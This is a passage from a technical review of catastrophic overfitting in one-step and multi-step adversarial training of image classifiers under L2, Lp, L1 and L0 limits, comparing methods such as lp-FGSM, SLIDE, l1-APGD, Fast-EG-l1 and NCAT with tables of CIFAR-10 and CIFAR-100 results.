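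Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, tested much larger L2 radii. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with the fast gradient method, which is FGSM without taking the gradient's sign, and attacked the trained networks under an L2 limit. They also trained on images altered by adding a pattern that depends on the correct label. The pattern's strength, β, is its size in the same norm as the attack.

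| L2 radius | Sign step of the same length | Original images | Images with added patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6/255 | No collapse | No collapse |
| 1.5 | 6.9/255 | No collapse | Collapse when β is close to the radius |
| 2 | 9.2/255 | Collapse at about this radius | Not reported |

This is direct evidence that pure L2 training can lose its robustness. It is less detailed than the evidence for FGSM, because the L2 results are accuracies measured after training and don't show how suddenly the robustness disappeared. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues point out that even a radius of 1.5 is noticeably larger than commonly used L2 radii, which helps explain why so few people have seen the failure.

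The norm still makes some difference when perturbations have the same L2 length. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's limit of 6/255 for FGSM training corresponds to an L2 length of about 1.3. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues followed the same 30-epoch schedule, and their L2 training avoided catastrophic overfitting at a radius of 1.5 but not at about 2. Following the gradient instead of its sign thus seems to allow a moderately larger radius.

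### Fixed norms between the two

Mehouachi and Jabari then trained networks with the general Lp step at several fixed values of p, keeping ε at 8/255. The maximum L2 length of this step is ε·d^(1/2−1/p), which falls quickly as p decreases. The comparison below shows that length alongside their CIFAR-10 results.

| p | Longest possible L2 length | Result over 30 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | Stable, but weak against L-infinity attacks |
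| 4 | 0.23 | Stable, but weak against L-infinity attacks |
| 16 | 1.05 | Near the highest p that remains stable |
| 32 | 1.35 | Collapse, later than with FGSM |
| Infinity | 1.74 | Collapse |

With p at 2 or 4, the networks reached only 20–40% accuracy under L-infinity PGD-50 across the datasets tested. The highest safe p varied by dataset. Training on CIFAR-100 collapsed at p = 16 and above, while training on SVHN stayed stable at higher values than training on CIFAR-10.

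Step length alone could produce this pattern. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* reports a similar threshold for plain FGSM on CIFAR-10. With a test radius of 8/255, training with steps of 5/255 was stable, but training with steps of 6/255 ended at 0.11% robust accuracy. The measured L2 lengths of those steps were 1.03 and 1.25. The networks and schedules differ, so the close agreement may be partly coincidence. Even so, it would take an experiment that varied p at a fixed L2 length to show that the norm itself matters.

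Mehouachi and Jabari also attacked the fixed-p networks under an L2 limit and found that accuracy barely depended on p. The stated radius is 8/255, so an L2 attacker can shift one colour value by eight steps only if every other value stays unchanged. Networks trained in quite different ways could easily have similar accuracy under such a weak attack.

There is good evidence that a perturbation's direction matters as well as its length. The 2021 paper that measured the FGSM threshold also tested training on perturbations from FGSM with a random start, each stretched to the full L2 length of a plain FGSM step. At ε = 8/255, plain FGSM training ended at 0% robust accuracy, while training on stretched perturbations ended at 34–36% when the original step was at most three quarters of ε. At 12/255, a step of half ε still avoided collapse, but three quarters of ε did not. With a shorter original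 step, the stretched perturbation pointed more in its random starting direction and followed the sign of the gradient less. The most random directions were also poor training attacks. At 8/255, the best checkpoint reached 34.05% with a step of a quarter of ε and 43.80% with three quarters.

### Choosing p for each image

A fixed p forces a choice between weak training and a risk of collapse, so Mehouachi and Jabari's method, lp-FGSM, sets p separately for every training image. It uses an approximation, accurate for q close to 1, of the cosine between the gradient and the Lp step:

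$$\cos\theta_p \approx \cos\theta \, \big(1 + (q-1)\,\Delta H\big)$$

The method aims to shrink the angle θ between the gradient and its sign vector by a fraction β. (This β has nothing to do with the pattern strength above.) Setting the left-hand side to cos((1 − β)θ) and solving for q gives

$$q = 1 + \frac{1}{\Delta H}\left(\frac{\cos((1-\beta)\theta)}{\cos\theta} - 1\right), \qquad p = \frac{q}{q-1}$$

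With β = 0 the step is FGSM, and with β = 1 it is meant to follow the L2 direction. For a gradient whose entries follow a bell curve, β = 0.01 gives a p of about 143 and β = 0.1 gives about 16. A more concentrated gradient generally leads to a lower p. The calculation needs only the gradient that FGSM already computes, so it adds about 2% to the training time.

Here only the training step uses an Lp norm. The test attacks all use L-infinity limits, so the results don't show robustness to L2 attacks. The most useful comparison follows Pan and Yao's benchmark protocol, with a ResNet-18, ε = 8/255 and three seeds per method. Two of the methods add a noisy starting point and a consistency term, which penalises differences between the network's outputs at the starting point and at the attacked image.

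| Training method, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack accuracy | Runs that collapsed | Time relative to FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| lp-FGSM | 46.77 ± 0.14% | 0 of 3 | 1.02 |
| lp-FGSM, noisy start, consistency term | 49.62 ± 0.18% | 0 of 3 | 1.42 |
| FGSM, noisy start, consistency term | 45.96 ± 5.85% | 1 of 3 | 1.40 |

The 49.62% figure thus depends on two additions unrelated to the norm. In one of the three FGSM control runs, accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images fell from 47% to 16% at epoch 37. The other two averaged 49.34% under AutoAttack, 0.28 points below the Lp version, so the main benefit of the Lp step appears to be stability, along with about three points of clean accuracy. One failure in three FGSM runs and none in three Lp runs is too little evidence to establish how much more stable the Lp method is.

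On CIFAR-100, lp-FGSM by itself collapsed with the β of 0.04 that worked on CIFAR-10. The collapse came late in training, after the checkpoint used for the benchmark, so the reported AutoAttack accuracy of 24.27% doesn't reflect it. Mehouachi and Jabari recommend a larger β for CIFAR-100. The version with the noisy start and consistency term remained stable, with an AutoAttack accuracy of 26.40%.

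Their other experiments are more favourable. Runs of 200 epochs on both datasets, at 8/255 and 16/255, showed some robust overfitting but no collapse. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in a thousand classes, fine-tuning at 6/255 gave 19.79% accuracy under PGD-50, against 17.12% for N-FGSM and 0.08% for plain FGSM. On CIFAR-10 with the larger network, lp-FGSM reached 25.89% under AutoAttack at 16/255, against 22.50% for N-FGSM. The baselines in this last set call for some caution, because FGSM with a random start scores 0.00% under PGD-50 at 8/255 in one table and 35.77% under AutoAttack, normally the harder test, in another. Those figures almost certainly come from different training runs, so the benchmark comparison is the better guide.

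### One-step DeepFool

Training can collapse even when the attack's step length isn't fixed. DeepFool estimates the distance to the nearest decision boundary from a linear approximation of the network, then moves the input just far enough to cross it. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, training on CIFAR-10 with a single DeepFool step collapsed under an L-infinity limit of 8/255 but not 6/255.

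The L2 collapse found by Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues is evidence that training can fail without a sign step. Some accounts draw the same conclusion from the DeepFool result, but it doesn't support this, because the L-infinity version of DeepFool also moves along a sign vector. It differs from FGSM in adapting the step length to each image and in using gradients of the network's class scores instead of the loss.

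The DeepFool collapse was also much slower. Accuracy under PGD-10 began to fall around epoch 36 and reached zero around epoch 65, whereas FGSM training in the same setting lost its robustness within about an epoch. After FGSM training, a step of about 20% of the full length did the most damage. After DeepFool training, longer steps along the attack direction still did more damage, but DeepFool's steps had become too short to work. Input gradients grew during the collapse, which would explain the shorter steps, because DeepFool estimates a smaller distance to the boundary when the gradient is steeper. The decision-boundary distortion that Kim and colleagues described therefore does not occur in every collapse.

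### Does gradient concentration cause the collapse?

Mehouachi and Jabari tracked PR, PR₁ and the entropy gap during FGSM training on CIFAR-10, and all three fell sharply as the network collapsed. In their supplementary material, they describe a moderate rise before the fall and a partial adjustment after it, and call the analysis preliminary. Because these changes coincided with the collapse, they could have caused it, resulted from it, or resulted from something else.

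The entropy gap is zero for a flat gradient and large when one coordinate dominates, so it should normally rise as gradients concentrate. Mehouachi and Jabari report that it falls instead. Gradients can concentrate while the gap falls if the largest coordinates grow and the smallest ones stop being negligible, but "concentration" is then too simple a description of how the gradient changes.

L2 training tests the proposed mechanism more directly. An L2 step points exactly along the gradient however concentrated the gradient is, yet training still collapses at a radius of about 2. Collapse therefore doesn't require a mismatch between the gradient and its sign vector, although that mismatch may explain why L-infinity training fails at a somewhat shorter length.

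The success of lp-FGSM doesn't settle the matter either, because lowering p both brings the step closer to the gradient and shortens it, and either change could prevent collapse. Mehouachi and Jabari also prove that adding random noise to a gradient very probably raises PR₁ if enough of the gradient's coordinates are smaller than the noise, which might explain why random starts help. But noise smaller than every coordinate tends to lower PR₁. A random start also adds noise to the image, and Mehouachi and Jabari acknowledge that random noise in the image need not become random noise in the gradient.

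Several other quantities, including gradient size, track the collapse at least as well. In the experiments from *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, training collapsed first on images with large gradients. Gradient size is distinct from concentration, since multiplying a gradient by ten changes neither PR₁ nor the entropy gap.

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, found that the L2 length of a multi-step L-infinity attack can also signal catastrophic overfitting. Their attack ends at a weighted average of the sign steps computed along its path. When the signs never change, the average lies at a corner of the L-infinity box and has the greatest possible length. With two equally weighted steps, changing a fraction f of the signs reduces the length to √(1 − f) of the maximum, so changing half of them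 leaves about 71%. During an FGSM collapse at 8/255, this length dropped together with accuracy under PGD-10. The drop appeared even with a two-step version of the attack, although that version fooled the network only 16% of the time. The length measures how much the gradient changes from one point to another, whereas PR₁ measures the gradient's shape at a single point, so this result supports the local linearity explanation more than the concentration one.

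Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that a linear approximation is more accurate for shorter perturbations, and this argument applies whichever norm defines the limit. To support it, they set varying fractions of the coordinates to zero in FGSM perturbations of size 8/255, which reduces the L2 length but leaves the L-infinity size unchanged. The error of the linear approximation depended strongly on the L2 length in both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

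The added-pattern experiments by Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues come closest to a causal test, because they changed the data but not the training method. In their main L-infinity experiments, FGSM training on the original images was stable at ε = 4/255 and 6/255, but collapsed when they added patterns of roughly the same strength as ε. Much weaker patterns had little effect, and much stronger ones were robust enough for the network to classify the images from the patterns alone. In one run at 6/255, the network used both the original image and the pattern until about epoch 8, then collapsed and relied only on the pattern. The trigger was an easy feature that an attacker could disrupt, and it was spread across the whole image, since each pattern changed every pixel value by the same amount. Measuring the participation ratio during these runs would show whether the gradients concentrate anyway,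 and whether they do so before the robustness disappears.

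## L1 training, with one step and with ten

An L1 limit caps the total absolute change to an image, so an attacker can spread the change across many coordinates or concentrate it in a few. The usual radius on CIFAR-10, ε = 12, allows an attacker to shift all 3,072 coordinates by about 1/255 each or to move 12 of them from 0 to 1. Training under this limit has collapsed with a standard ten-step attack, whereas multi-step L-infinity training has collapsed only at large radii or with unusually long steps.

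### Why L1 attacks change so few coordinates

If the loss is linear, changing coordinate i by δᵢ alters it by gᵢδᵢ and uses up |δᵢ| of the budget. Each unit of budget spent on that coordinate therefore buys a rise of |gᵢ|, and the best plan is to spend everything on the coordinate with the largest gradient:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_j)\,e_j, \qquad j = \arg\max_i |g_i|$$

Here eⱼ is a vector with a 1 at coordinate j and zeros elsewhere. The general Lp step converges to the same step as p approaches 1, because q then grows without limit and the largest gradient entry outweighs the others.

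Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, point out that this makes L1 PGD very inefficient. Each iteration changes a single coordinate, so a ten-step attack could alter at most ten of the 3,072. Their alternative is SLIDE, short for sparse L1 descent, which selects a fixed share of the coordinates with the largest gradients and moves them all by the same amount:

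$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi\!\left(\delta + \gamma\,\frac{e}{\|e\|_1}\right), \qquad e_i = \begin{cases} \mathrm{sign}(g_i) & \text{if } |g_i| \text{ is among the largest} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The symbol γ is the step size, and Π projects the perturbation back onto the allowed set. SLIDE also skips any coordinate already at 0 or 1 whose gradient points out of range. By default, each step changes 1% of the coordinates, or 31 in a CIFAR-10 image. This is still a coordinate step, since the other 99% are unchanged.

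Croce and Hein (2021) ran SLIDE in *Mind the Box* at ε = 12 with a step size of 3.06, so each step moves 31 coordinates by about 0.1 each. If the same 31 have the largest gradients at every step, and none reaches the edge of its valid range, the perturbation reaches the L1 limit in four steps, with each coordinate moved by 0.39. After that, more steps help only if the largest gradients shift to other coordinates, because repeating the same step leaves the perturbation unchanged.

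### What the limits on pixel values change

Colour values run only from 0 to 1, so a single coordinate can rarely use up a budget of 12. Croce and Hein worked out the best step when the perturbed image must also stay in that range. It changes the coordinate with the largest gradient as far as the range allows, then the one with the next largest, and so on until the budget runs out.

For four pixels with gradients 4, 3, 2 and 1 and an L1 budget of 1, the best step is (1, 0, 0, 0) if pixel values have no limits. If the values can't exceed 1 and start at 0.7, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, the first pixel can rise by only 0.3 and the second by 0.6, which leaves 0.1 for the third. The best step is then (0.3, 0.6, 0.1, 0).

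A pixel value drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 can move by 0.5 on average in a given direction before leaving that range, so using up an L1 budget of 12 should take a little over 24 coordinates. Croce and Hein calculate about 24.67. Pixel values in real images are not uniformly distributed, but the result gives some support to SLIDE's use of 31 coordinates, which Tramèr and Boneh had introduced for efficiency. It also shows a limitation of SLIDE, which uses a fixed number of coordinates even though the ideal number depends on the image and its gradient.

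Another weak point is how attacks return the perturbation to the allowed set. Earlier L1 attacks projected the perturbation onto the L1 ball and then clipped the pixel values, and the clipping wastes part of the budget. Suppose two pixels start at 0.8 and 0, the maximum pixel value is 1, the radius is 1, and a step tries to raise both pixels by 1. Projection onto the L1 ball reduces each rise to 0.5, and clipping then reduces the first to 0.2, which leaves 0.3 of the budget unused. Projecting exactly onto the intersection of the L1 ball and the pixel range gives rises of 0.2 and 0.8, which use the full budget.

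Croce and Hein prove that the approximate projection never lands further from the original image, in L1 distance, than the exact one. In their simulations, the gap was large when an update changed fewer than 50 coordinates, and SLIDE changes 31. SLIDE therefore has trouble reaching much of the outer part of the allowed set. The exact projection takes essentially the same time to compute, and switching to it made SLIDE slightly stronger.

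### An attack with an adjustable number of coordinates

Croce and Hein's attack, l1-APGD, uses the exact projection and adjusts both the step size and the number of coordinates it changes. For testing, it starts by changing 20% of the coordinates with a step size equal to the radius, ε. At each checkpoint, it counts the coordinates changed by the best perturbation so far, and the next updates change two thirds as many. If that count has barely fallen since the last checkpoint, the attack divides the step size by 1.5, with a minimum of ε/10. Otherwise it resets the step size to ε and restarts from the best perturbation. Checkpoints come every 4% of the steps, rounded up, so a ten-step attack makes these adjustments at every step.

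On the two networks Croce and Hein used for this comparison, 25 steps of l1-APGD reduced accuracy more than 100 steps of SLIDE. They then built l1-AutoAttack, the L1 counterpart of the standard AutoAttack, from two versions of l1-APGD, another gradient-based attack, and Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients.

### The ten-step collapse

Croce and Hein trained a network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 12 with ten-step SLIDE and tracked its accuracy over 30 epochs under both the training attack and 100-step l1-APGD. At first the network resisted both. Around iteration 4,000, its accuracy under l1-APGD fell abruptly to close to 0%, while it remained very robust to ten-step SLIDE. This is a clear case of catastrophic overfitting with a multi-step attack. Ordinary overfitting to the training set cannot explain the fall, because it occurred on training images as well as test images.

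Two changes to the training attack prevented the collapse.

| Ten-step training attack | Collapse | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SLIDE, 1% of coordinates | Yes, around iteration 4,000 | Close to 0% |
| SLIDE, 5% of coordinates | No | About 50% |
| l1-APGD | No | 59.7% |

The last figure counts an image as correct only if the network withstood five different attacks, none of them part of l1-AutoAttack. Under l1-AutoAttack, the network scored 60.3%, and Croce and Hein suspect that it had overfitted very slightly to l1-APGD. The next best network in their comparison scored 51.9% under l1-AutoAttack.

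Croce and Hein attribute the 50% result to a weaker training attack, because SLIDE did less damage to most networks when it changed more than 1% of the coordinates. However, on three of the four networks trained against L1 attacks, SLIDE was slightly stronger at 3% than at 1%. They tested 3% and 10% but not 5%, so it is plausible, though not certain, that the denser training attack was weaker for the network in question.

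Croce and Hein write that they have "no final explanation" for the collapse. They hypothesize that standard L1 PGD produces examples that nearly all change a similar number of coordinates, so training never covers the rest of the allowed set. The success of l1-APGD fits this hypothesis, since its number of coordinates varies. But for training, they started l1-APGD with 5% of the coordinates, the same density at which SLIDE training did not collapse. The denser start alone might explain the stability, though a stronger search or the exact projection could also have contributed.

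It is also unclear how much of the failure comes from the test attack's extra steps and how much from its different search method. The test uses l1-APGD with 100 steps, ten times as many as the training attack. Running SLIDE for 100 steps on the collapsed network would separate the two effects, but Croce and Hein do not report that experiment.

### Earlier failures

Other researchers had already struggled with L1 training. Croce and Hein cite *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), in which Maini, Wong and Kolter found that training with L1 PGD severely obscured the network's gradients and left it with less than 8% robust accuracy at ε = 12. Croce and Hein also cite a 2020 paper by Liu and colleagues on gated batch normalisation, in which a stronger attack reduced accuracy to less than half the figure measured with L1 PGD. Both groups obtained their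 best L1 robustness by training against several norms at once.

These final accuracies are weaker evidence than Croce and Hein's training curves. A network with robust accuracy below 8% may have collapsed or may never have become robust, and a network whose robust accuracy has halved is still partly robust.

Tramèr and Boneh had also noticed overfitting when SLIDE always changed the same share of coordinates, so they chose the share at random and took 20 steps. Their L1-trained network reached 66.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a smaller radius of about 7.8, under several attacks that included a version of SLIDE with 100 steps and 20 restarts. Their tests predate l1-APGD, so the true figure is probably lower, but L1 training evidently doesn't always fail. Choosing the share at random also adds variety without l1-APGD's other features, which gives Croce and Hein's hypothesis a little independent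 support.

### Overfitting to sparse changes

*Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (2023), by Jiang, Liu and colleagues, reports that L1 training is more likely to suffer catastrophic overfitting than L2 or L-infinity training. It links the problem to coordinate steps, which are strongly biased towards sparse perturbations, meaning those that change few coordinates. The network overfits to these perturbations and becomes vulnerable to denser ones.

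Jiang and colleagues' explanation differs slightly from Croce and Hein's hypothesis. Croce and Hein emphasise that the number of coordinates doesn't vary, whereas Jiang and colleagues emphasise that it is too small. Making SLIDE denser prevented collapse even though the share of coordinates was still fixed, which favours Jiang and colleagues' explanation.

This explanation cannot apply unchanged to an L0 limit, where every allowed change is sparse. For that case, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against l0 Bounded Perturbations* attributes catastrophic overfitting to one-step attacks choosing poor pixel locations.

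If a network trained under an L1 limit is vulnerable to denser perturbations, its training attack missed them. This vulnerability is weaker evidence about the cause, because sparser perturbations with the same L1 norm also have a larger L2 norm. For example, a total change of 12 spread evenly over k coordinates has an L2 norm of 12/√k.

| Coordinates changed | Change to each | L2 length |
|---|---|---|
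| 12 | 1 | 3.46 |
| 31 (1%) | 0.39 | 2.16 |
| 154 (5%) | 0.08 | 0.97 |
| 3,072 (all) | 0.004 | 0.22 |

One-step L2 training on CIFAR-10 collapses at a radius of about 2. SLIDE's default setting gives an L2 length just above that, and the 5% setting that prevented collapse gives one well below it. The comparison is loose because SLIDE takes ten steps and may select different coordinates each time. Still, Croce and Hein's remedy changed both the density of the perturbations and their L2 length, so either change could have prevented the collapse. An experiment that varied the number of coordinates while keeping the L2 length fixed would separate the two effects.

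### A Euclidean step under an L1 limit

Jiang and colleagues' remedy is to stop choosing coordinates. Their method, Fast-EG-l1, follows the whole gradient, as an L2 attack does, and then projects the result onto an L1 ball:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{\varepsilon_{\text{train}}}\!\left(\delta + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\;\frac{\nabla L}{\|\nabla L\|_2}\right), \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{train}} = 2\varepsilon$$

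The EG stands for Euclidean geometry. Training uses one such step per batch.

The earlier gradient of (4, 3, 2, 1) with a budget of 1 illustrates the difference. For simplicity, ignore the limits on pixel values and keep the training radius at 1. The gradient's L2 length is √30, or 5.48, so a Euclidean step of length 1 is

$$(0.73,\; 0.55,\; 0.37,\; 0.18)$$

The absolute changes add up to 1.83, which is over budget. Projection onto the L1 ball subtracts the same amount from every change and sets any that would turn negative to zero. Subtracting about 0.21 brings the total to 1 and eliminates the smallest change:

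$$(0.52,\; 0.33,\; 0.15,\; 0)$$

A step on the single largest coordinate gives (1, 0, 0, 0), with a predicted rise in loss of 4. The Euclidean step changes three coordinates instead of one, and its predicted rise is about 3.37, roughly a sixth less. With the training radius doubled to 2, the Euclidean step needs no projection, so it changes all four coordinates and its predicted rise is 5.48.

The step size of √ε has a natural interpretation. No colour value can change by more than 1, so the square of each change is at most its absolute size. Adding these up gives

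$$\|\delta\|_2^2 = \sum_i \delta_i^2 \;\le\; \sum_i |\delta_i| \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

An allowed perturbation therefore has an L2 length of at most √ε. At ε = 12 this maximum is 3.46, reached by moving twelve coordinates from one extreme of their range to the other. Fast-EG-l1 takes a step of that maximum length, and the projection usually makes it much shorter.

If the 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 gradient follow a bell curve, and we again ignore the limits on pixel values, the raw step from the original image has an L1 size of about 153. Projecting it to the doubled radius of 24 leaves about 770 coordinates changed, while projecting to 12 would leave about 435. SLIDE changes 31 at a time. At the doubled radius, the projected perturbation has an L2 length of only about 1.1, roughly half that of a change of 12 spread over 31 coordinates. Real gradients may be more concentrated, which would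 make the perturbation sparser and longer. As with the denser version of SLIDE, the remedy for sparsity probably also reduces the perturbation's L2 length.

### How much the Euclidean step helps

Jiang and colleagues compared their method with AutoPGD, the adaptive attack described above as l1-APGD, and with several methods first developed for L-infinity training. One of these, NuAT, penalises the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix of changes that an attack causes in the network's outputs across a batch. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, with training times for CIFAR-10.

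| Training method | CIFAR-10, ε = 12 | Hours | CIFAR-100, ε = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD | 55.77% | 2.58 | 42.18% |
| Fast-EG-l1 | 50.27% | 0.67 | 38.03% |
| NuAT | 48.35% | 1.01 | 36.46% |
| ATTA | 46.57% | 0.67 | 33.74% |
| N-FGSM | 44.21% | 0.65 | 35.79% |
| GradAlign | 36.38% | 1.52 | 33.19% |
| FGSM, random start | 36.29% | 0.76 | 33.23% |

Fast-EG-l1 is the most robust of the fast methods on both datasets. AutoPGD is 5.5 points better on CIFAR-10 but takes almost four times as long. On ImageNet100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, Fast-EG-l1 reaches 46.74% at ε = 72, slightly ahead of NuAT's 45.82%, and is about a quarter faster.

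Jiang and colleagues also varied the training radius on CIFAR-10 while testing at ε = 12.

| Training radius | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 69.70% | 38.15% |
| 1.5ε | 78.35% | 48.85% |
| 2ε | 76.14% | 50.27% |
| 2.5ε | 72.77% | 49.63% |
| 3ε | 70.05% | 48.10% |

The larger radius contributes most of the gain. When the training radius equals the test radius, the Euclidean step is only two points better than FGSM with a random start, so both the training radius and the step direction have to change. This is consistent with the sparsity explanation, because a larger radius lets more coordinates stay nonzero after the projection.

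The first row is also odd because both accuracies are lower at ε than at 1.5ε, even though training on weaker examples usually leaves clean accuracy higher. The ε run may have collapsed, with the table reporting an early checkpoint from before the network had learned much, but the accuracies alone cannot confirm this.

### How remedies for L-infinity training fare

GradAlign falls furthest short of its L-infinity results. Under L1, its accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 is indistinguishable from that of FGSM with a random start, and training takes twice as long. Aligning neighbouring gradients may make the linear approximation more accurate, but it leaves the training attack as sparse as before, so GradAlign would not be expected to solve the problem if sparse perturbations are the cause.

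N-FGSM beats FGSM with a random start by eight points on CIFAR-10 but by only 2.6 points on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 gain may come from N-FGSM's random noise, which changes many coordinates that a coordinate step would leave alone. On the larger ImageNet100, N-FGSM scored 30.28%, more than six points below FGSM with a random start. The method is therefore much less dependable under L1 than under L-infinity.

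None of the scores in the comparison is close to zero, so the table does not show how often each method collapsed. FGSM with a random start probably collapsed, and its 36% probably comes from an earlier checkpoint. In *Toward Efficient Robust Training against Union of ℓp Threat Models* (Sriramanan, Gor and Feizi, 2022), the same method ended at 0.0% on CIFAR-10 but reached 32.5% with early stopping. The NuAT results are harder to reconcile. NuAT scored 48.35% in Jiang and colleagues' comparison, while Sriramanan and colleagues got 1.2% at the end of training and 36.1% with early stopping. Some difference between the two training recipes must have a large effect.

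### One-step L1 training with a growing radius

Sriramanan and colleagues tried to train a network to resist attacks in several norms using only one attack step per batch, and L1 was the main difficulty. Their L1 attack starts from random noise and takes the best step within the limits on pixel values, changing the coordinates with the largest gradients first. Training with this attack alone did not prevent collapse. Accuracy on attacked validation images fell close to zero while accuracy on attacked training images stayed high.

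Ordinary overfitting could have caused that gap, so the curvature of the loss is useful additional evidence. In FGSM training with a random start, curvature grew by several orders of magnitude when robustness disappeared. Almost every run with that method, and with NuAT, failed catastrophically.

Their remedy, NCAT-l1, combines NuAT with a curriculum. The radius grows linearly from 0 to 12 and stays there for the last ten of 100 epochs. The penalty on the network's outputs grows with the radius. Sriramanan and colleagues report these final results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in their supplementary material.

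| One-step training method | Clean accuracy | L1 robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 89.9% | 0.0% |
| FGSM, random start, early stopping | 71.8% | 32.5% |
| NuAT | 92.8% | 1.2% |
| NuAT, early stopping | 81.2% | 36.1% |
| NCAT-l1 | 80.6% | 55.5% |

In the main comparison, NCAT-l1 reached 55.9% and training with ten-step l1-APGD reached 59.5%, so one-step L1 training can come within four points of the ten-step version. Five further runs of NCAT-l1 averaged 55.51%, with a standard deviation of 0.14 points, and none collapsed. These accuracies are higher than Jiang and colleagues', but they do not show that NCAT-l1 beats Fast-EG-l1, because the recipes differ in other ways, including NCAT's averaging of the network's weights over time.

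NCAT-l1 seems to need both NuAT and the curriculum. NuAT without the curriculum collapsed around epoch 50, and the curriculum only delayed the collapse of FGSM training. Since NCAT-l1 spends just ten epochs at or near the full radius, it may also be delaying a collapse rather than preventing it. Holding the radius at 12 for another 50 epochs would test this.

The curvature measurements complicate the local linearity explanation. NuAT and NCAT-l1 had almost the same curvature until NuAT failed, and Sriramanan and colleagues conclude that low curvature alone does not guarantee stable training. However, the two runs are not fully comparable, because the curriculum had brought NCAT-l1 only a little over halfway to the full radius when NuAT failed. At the same curvature, a loss is closer to linear across a small ball than across a large one. The result rules out a fixed curvature threshold as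 a warning of failure, but a threshold that depends on the radius could still work.

### Training for several norms at once

Training against more than one norm can make a network look more robust than it is. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, against gradient-based L-infinity, L1 and L2 attacks together. The networks seemed to resist all three, but attacks that don't use gradients cut accuracy under the combined threat to about 50%.

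Tramèr and Boneh traced the problem to the network's first layer, which had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are black, and an L-infinity attack with ε = 0.3 cannot raise them above that threshold. An L1 attack can, because it may change a single pixel by much more. But the loss is flat until the pixel reaches the threshold, where it jumps, so the gradient is zero and does not guide the attack toward that change. Networks trained only against L1 attacks on MNIST appeared to be truly robust. The combined training thus produced gradient masking even with a multi-step attack. This is not a demonstrated case of catastrophic overfitting, because the paper does not show a sudden loss of robustness and about half the accuracy survived.

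Later methods for CIFAR-10 avoided outright collapse but generally needed a lot of computation. Maini, Wong and Kolter's multi steepest descent (MSD) tries the best step for each norm at every iteration and keeps whichever raises the loss most. It takes 50 iterations when used for training. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021), also by Croce and Hein, shows that alternating between L1 and L-infinity attacks during training is enough to give similar robustness against L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together. This method, E-AT, can make a network that already resists attacks in one norm robust to all three with three epochs of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10.

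Sriramanan and colleagues adopted the same alternation in NCAT, but with a single attack step per batch and no earlier robust training. The table shows their results for a ResNet-18, with radii of 12 for L1, 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L-infinity. The last column counts an image as correct only if the network withstands the attacks under all three limits. MAX, Tramèr and Boneh's strategy, trains on whichever norm's attack produces the highest loss, and NCAT+ uses a stronger penalty than NCAT.

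| Training method | Attack steps per batch | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAX | 30 | 48.6% | 66.0% | 45.7% | 44.0% |
| MSD | 50 | 49.5% | 65.9% | 44.9% | 43.9% |
| E-AT | 10 | 53.6% | 67.5% | 42.7% | 42.4% |
| NCAT | 1 | 46.9% | 67.0% | 46.0% | 42.6% |
| NCAT+ | 1 | 48.4% | 65.7% | 46.1% | 43.7% |
| l1-APGD, L1 only | 10 | 59.5% | 64.9% | 22.1% | 22.1% |
| NCAT-l1, L1 only | 1 | 55.9% | 67.0% | 38.0% | 37.9% |

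NCAT+ uses one attack step instead of 30 and comes within 0.3 points of the best result, although its clean accuracy is about three points lower. Its weakness relative to the other methods is again L1, where E-AT is more than five points ahead. A version of NCAT that attacked under all three limits in every batch scored 40.4% against the combined threat, lower than the version that alternated between two.

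Two tests give good evidence that gradient masking is not inflating these scores. Square Attack, which needs no gradients, was less successful than the gradient-based attacks, leaving NCAT with 60.1% accuracy under an L1 limit. When Sriramanan and colleagues increased the attack radius, accuracy also fell steadily to zero, as it should if gradients still point towards successful attacks. On the larger WideResNet-28-10, however, NCAT reached 44.6% accuracy against the combined threat, compared with 47.4% for MAX, so the one-step method gained less from the extra capacity.

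## L0 training, where only a few pixels may change

An L0 limit caps the number of pixels an attacker may change, so unlike an L1 limit, it rules out small changes spread over the whole image. In the experiments below, a pixel counts once even if all three of its colour values change, and the usual test limit on CIFAR-10 is 20 of the 1,024 pixels. One-step training under an L0 limit can leave a network with no robustness. Networks trained with twenty steps have some robustness, but often much less than their accuracy under the training attack suggests.

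### Why the L0 set is not convex

The L-infinity, L2 and L1 sets are convex, meaning that the straight line between any two members stays inside the set, but the L0 set is not. For example, if a black image has two pixels and only one may change, the L0 set contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), which changes both pixels.

PGD moves in small steps, but under an L0 limit an attack can't shift gradually from one pixel to another. A gradient step normally changes every pixel. The projection then keeps only the few largest changes, so the remaining change may point in quite a different direction from the gradient. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, blame this for the gradient masking they found across sparse attacks. *FocusBranch* (2026), which covers methods for proving that a network withstands L0 attacks, likewise names non-convexity as a main difficulty. There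 are also about 5 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 pixels out of 1,024, so an attack can try only a tiny fraction of them.

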